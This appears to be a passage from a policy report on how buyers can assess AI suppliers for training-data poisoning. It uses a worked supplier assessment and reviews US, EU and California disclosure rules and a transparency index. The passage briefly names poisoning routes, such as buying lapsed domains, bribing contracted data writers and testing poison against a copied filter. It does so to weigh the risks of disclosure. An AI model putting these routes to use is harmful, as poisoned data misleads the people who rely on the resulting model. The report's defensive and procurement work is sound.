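| PO.5.3, monitor development environments | Alerts from the past year and what staff did about them | Have an engineer alter a dummy dataset and see whether anyone responds | "We monitor our systems around the clock" |
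| PW.8.2, retest after changes | Test reports from before and after the last change of data | Check that the reports match the hash of the model on sale | A score on a public benchmark |
| RV.2.2 and RV.3.1, respond and find causes | Criteria for withdrawing the model, and proof that the supplier kept its data and earlier releases | Name one odd answer and have the supplier trace its likely source | "We take all reports seriously" |

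The hollow answers may all be true. Their fault is that a supplier with poor controls could give them just as easily.

### Assessing Fernhill

Brindle's assessor starts with provenance. Fernhill produces a record for each of the 52,000 purchased examples, and the assessor traces 60 of them to the contracting firm's delivery files without finding an error, so probably fewer than 5 per cent of the records are false. For the web text, Fernhill has records by domain, many of which list ownership as "unknown". Fernhill meets PW.3.2 because it has documented these gaps.

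Fernhill partly meets PW.3.1. It screened the purchased examples, and in tests the screening caught 180 of Fernhill's own 200 documents and 41 of the assessor's 50. The second rate is slightly lower, as one would expect with unfamiliar material. But Fernhill ran only quality filters and duplicate removal on the web text, and it has never measured whether either finds poison.

For PS.1.2, Fernhill says it continuously monitors the integrity of its data. When the assessor asks for the manifest and the log, Fernhill sends a security policy and its cloud provider's compliance certificate. The policy describes what Fernhill intends to do, and the certificate covers the provider's operations. Neither shows whether anyone changed Fernhill's files. The assessor should record this task as "not shown", which is fairer than "not done" and leads to the same caution.

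Fernhill trained its current model months ago, so hashing its files today can't fill the gap. But it can compare the purchased examples with the contracting firm's copies, and a sample of the web text with Common Crawl's archive. Brindle might reasonably buy the assistant for general questions, use approved answers for pesticides and poisonous plants, and hold back part of the payment until Fernhill makes those comparisons.

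### US federal purchasing after January 2026

Most suppliers answer such questions only because a customer insists, and the US government used to insist. From 2024, a standard government-wide process required agencies to collect a Secure Software Development Attestation Form from companies that sold them software. The Trump administration dropped a plan to write this process into the government's main procurement regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

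On 23 January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ended the requirement with a memorandum, Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). It rescinds the two memoranda that the form was based on and criticises them for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and adopt assurance policies that match their risks. They may still use the form, and may require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials on request.

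The change removed less protection for training data than it might seem. The form drew on the SSDF, which has no tasks on training data, so a company could sign it without checking its training data for poisoning. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form also covered only a subset of the SSDF's practices. Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that the form was especially burdensome. He believes that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF. His opinion is informed, but he is an interested party and his opinion is not data on how many organisations have adopted the framework.

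Vought refers agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices" but does not mention AI or SP 800-218A. An agency that buys a language model can still put the profile's data tasks in its contract, and now has more freedom to do so, but it has no common form to start from. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the new, ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for sellers. One agency may ask a supplier detailed questions about its data while another asks none.

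### Duties in the European Union and California

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate the training data. The words "where appropriate" are open to interpretation, and a gardening assistant would probably not count as high-risk. The duty is not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

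A different duty already applies to general-purpose models. Article 53(1)(d) requires their providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Around the time the EU's enforcement powers began in August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). These counts depend on what researchers could find, because there is no official registry. Each provider publishes its summary wherever it likes, according to Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency*.

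OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, which came from public datasets, partners, OpenAI's own crawler, users of ChatGPT and Codex, outside vendors and other AI models. That is enough for a buyer to draw up a list of routes like the one for Fernhill. But OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which of its archives it used. OpenAI lists the most important crawled websites only by category, such as academic repositories and government resources, and identifies some third-party models only as "specialized".

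The summary does not cover poisoning, provenance records or protection against tampering. Providers must describe how they respect copyright reservations and remove illegal content, and they can add other information in an optional field, which OpenAI left empty. OpenAI mentions hash-matching as a way to exclude unlawful material, which is not evidence that it checks its own files for changes. A buyer can still use the summary to ask better questions. For example, OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as its latest date of data collection and released the model on 3 September, so a buyer could ask how it screened the data it collected shortly before release.

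AIAL found that no provider named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for domain names. *GPAI Training Transparency* also gives each summary two letter grades. The summary for DeepSeek-V4 received two D+ grades, and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F. The grades are independent, but they apply to the summaries rather than the data, so a provider could earn an A for a clear and complete account of a poisoned dataset.

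OpenAI and Anthropic also gave only broad descriptions in their first filings under California's Training Data Transparency Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The Act calls for a "high-level summary", and the companies regard details of specific datasets as commercially sensitive.

### Disclosure in practice

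*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of what developers reveal. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each recording whether a company had made a particular piece of information public. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously published, but the evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 is stronger than the evidence that it declined.

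Training data was among the weakest areas. Companies scored an average of 31 per cent on how they acquired data and 15 per cent on its properties, such as size, languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

Twenty of the indicators concern data, but none specifically covers poisoning, integrity checks or protection against tampering. A company could mention such checks when describing its data processing, but it would not have to. Like the profile, the index covers protecting weights more directly than protecting data. It has an indicator for measures against theft of a model's weights, which eight companies met.

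IBM met all 20 of the index's data indicators, including one for giving a third party direct access to the data. Such access makes verification possible, but meeting that indicator doesn't mean anyone used the access to look for poisoned data.

Developers' own documentation can be even vaguer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the statement "we conduct diligence on the training data that we use" from Anthropic's published material for Claude 4. The statement contains no method, result or date, so it would belong in the last column of the assessor's table, although Anthropic may well have examined its data thoroughly.

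Most of this evidence concerns disclosure. The federal form was an attestation, but it did not cover training data. The index and AIAL's grades are independent checks of whether a company has disclosed something, and neither involves testing whether the data is sound. A buyer could easily mistake a supplier's high transparency score for evidence that its data is sound.

### Reasons to publish more, and reasons not to

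Outsiders can find weaknesses in data they know about. Carlini and colleagues could check for lapsed domains and warn the maintainers only because the lists of web addresses were public. Disclosure also helps buyers when a popular dataset turns out to be poisoned. If their supplier has named its datasets, they can find out the same day whether they are affected.

Commercial secrecy is a fair reason for a developer to withhold some details, such as the proportions in which it mixes its sources, but a less convincing reason to withhold whether it checks file hashes. Legal exposure is probably the stronger motive, because a developer that lists its sources may give future claimants evidence. Wan and colleagues observe that copyright litigation discourages developers from being open about data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, and AIAL mentions that Reddit sued the company in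 2025 over alleged scraping of users' comments.

IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose in detail, but its position may be unusual. The three highest scorers on the index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, which may have more power than consumers to demand answers. That would be encouraging for buyers like Brindle. However, one company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses.

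How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on its detail. Developers are already widely known to use Common Crawl, so naming it reveals little. A list of the small sites that Fernhill repeats several times in training would be much more useful to an attacker, who could buy a lapsed domain or post comments on a site. An attacker who knew the names of Fernhill's contracted writers could try to bribe them, and one with a copy of its filter could test poison privately. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can describe how they protect model weights in enough detail to satisfy the index with little or no loss of security. The same is probably true of a statement that Fernhill signs its manifests and catches about 90 per cent of planted test documents.

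Fernhill could therefore publish the types of source it uses, the checks it runs and their results, and show the sensitive details to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect most of its trade secrets and give attackers little help. It would reduce the legal risk less, because a court could order Fernhill to produce the same records.
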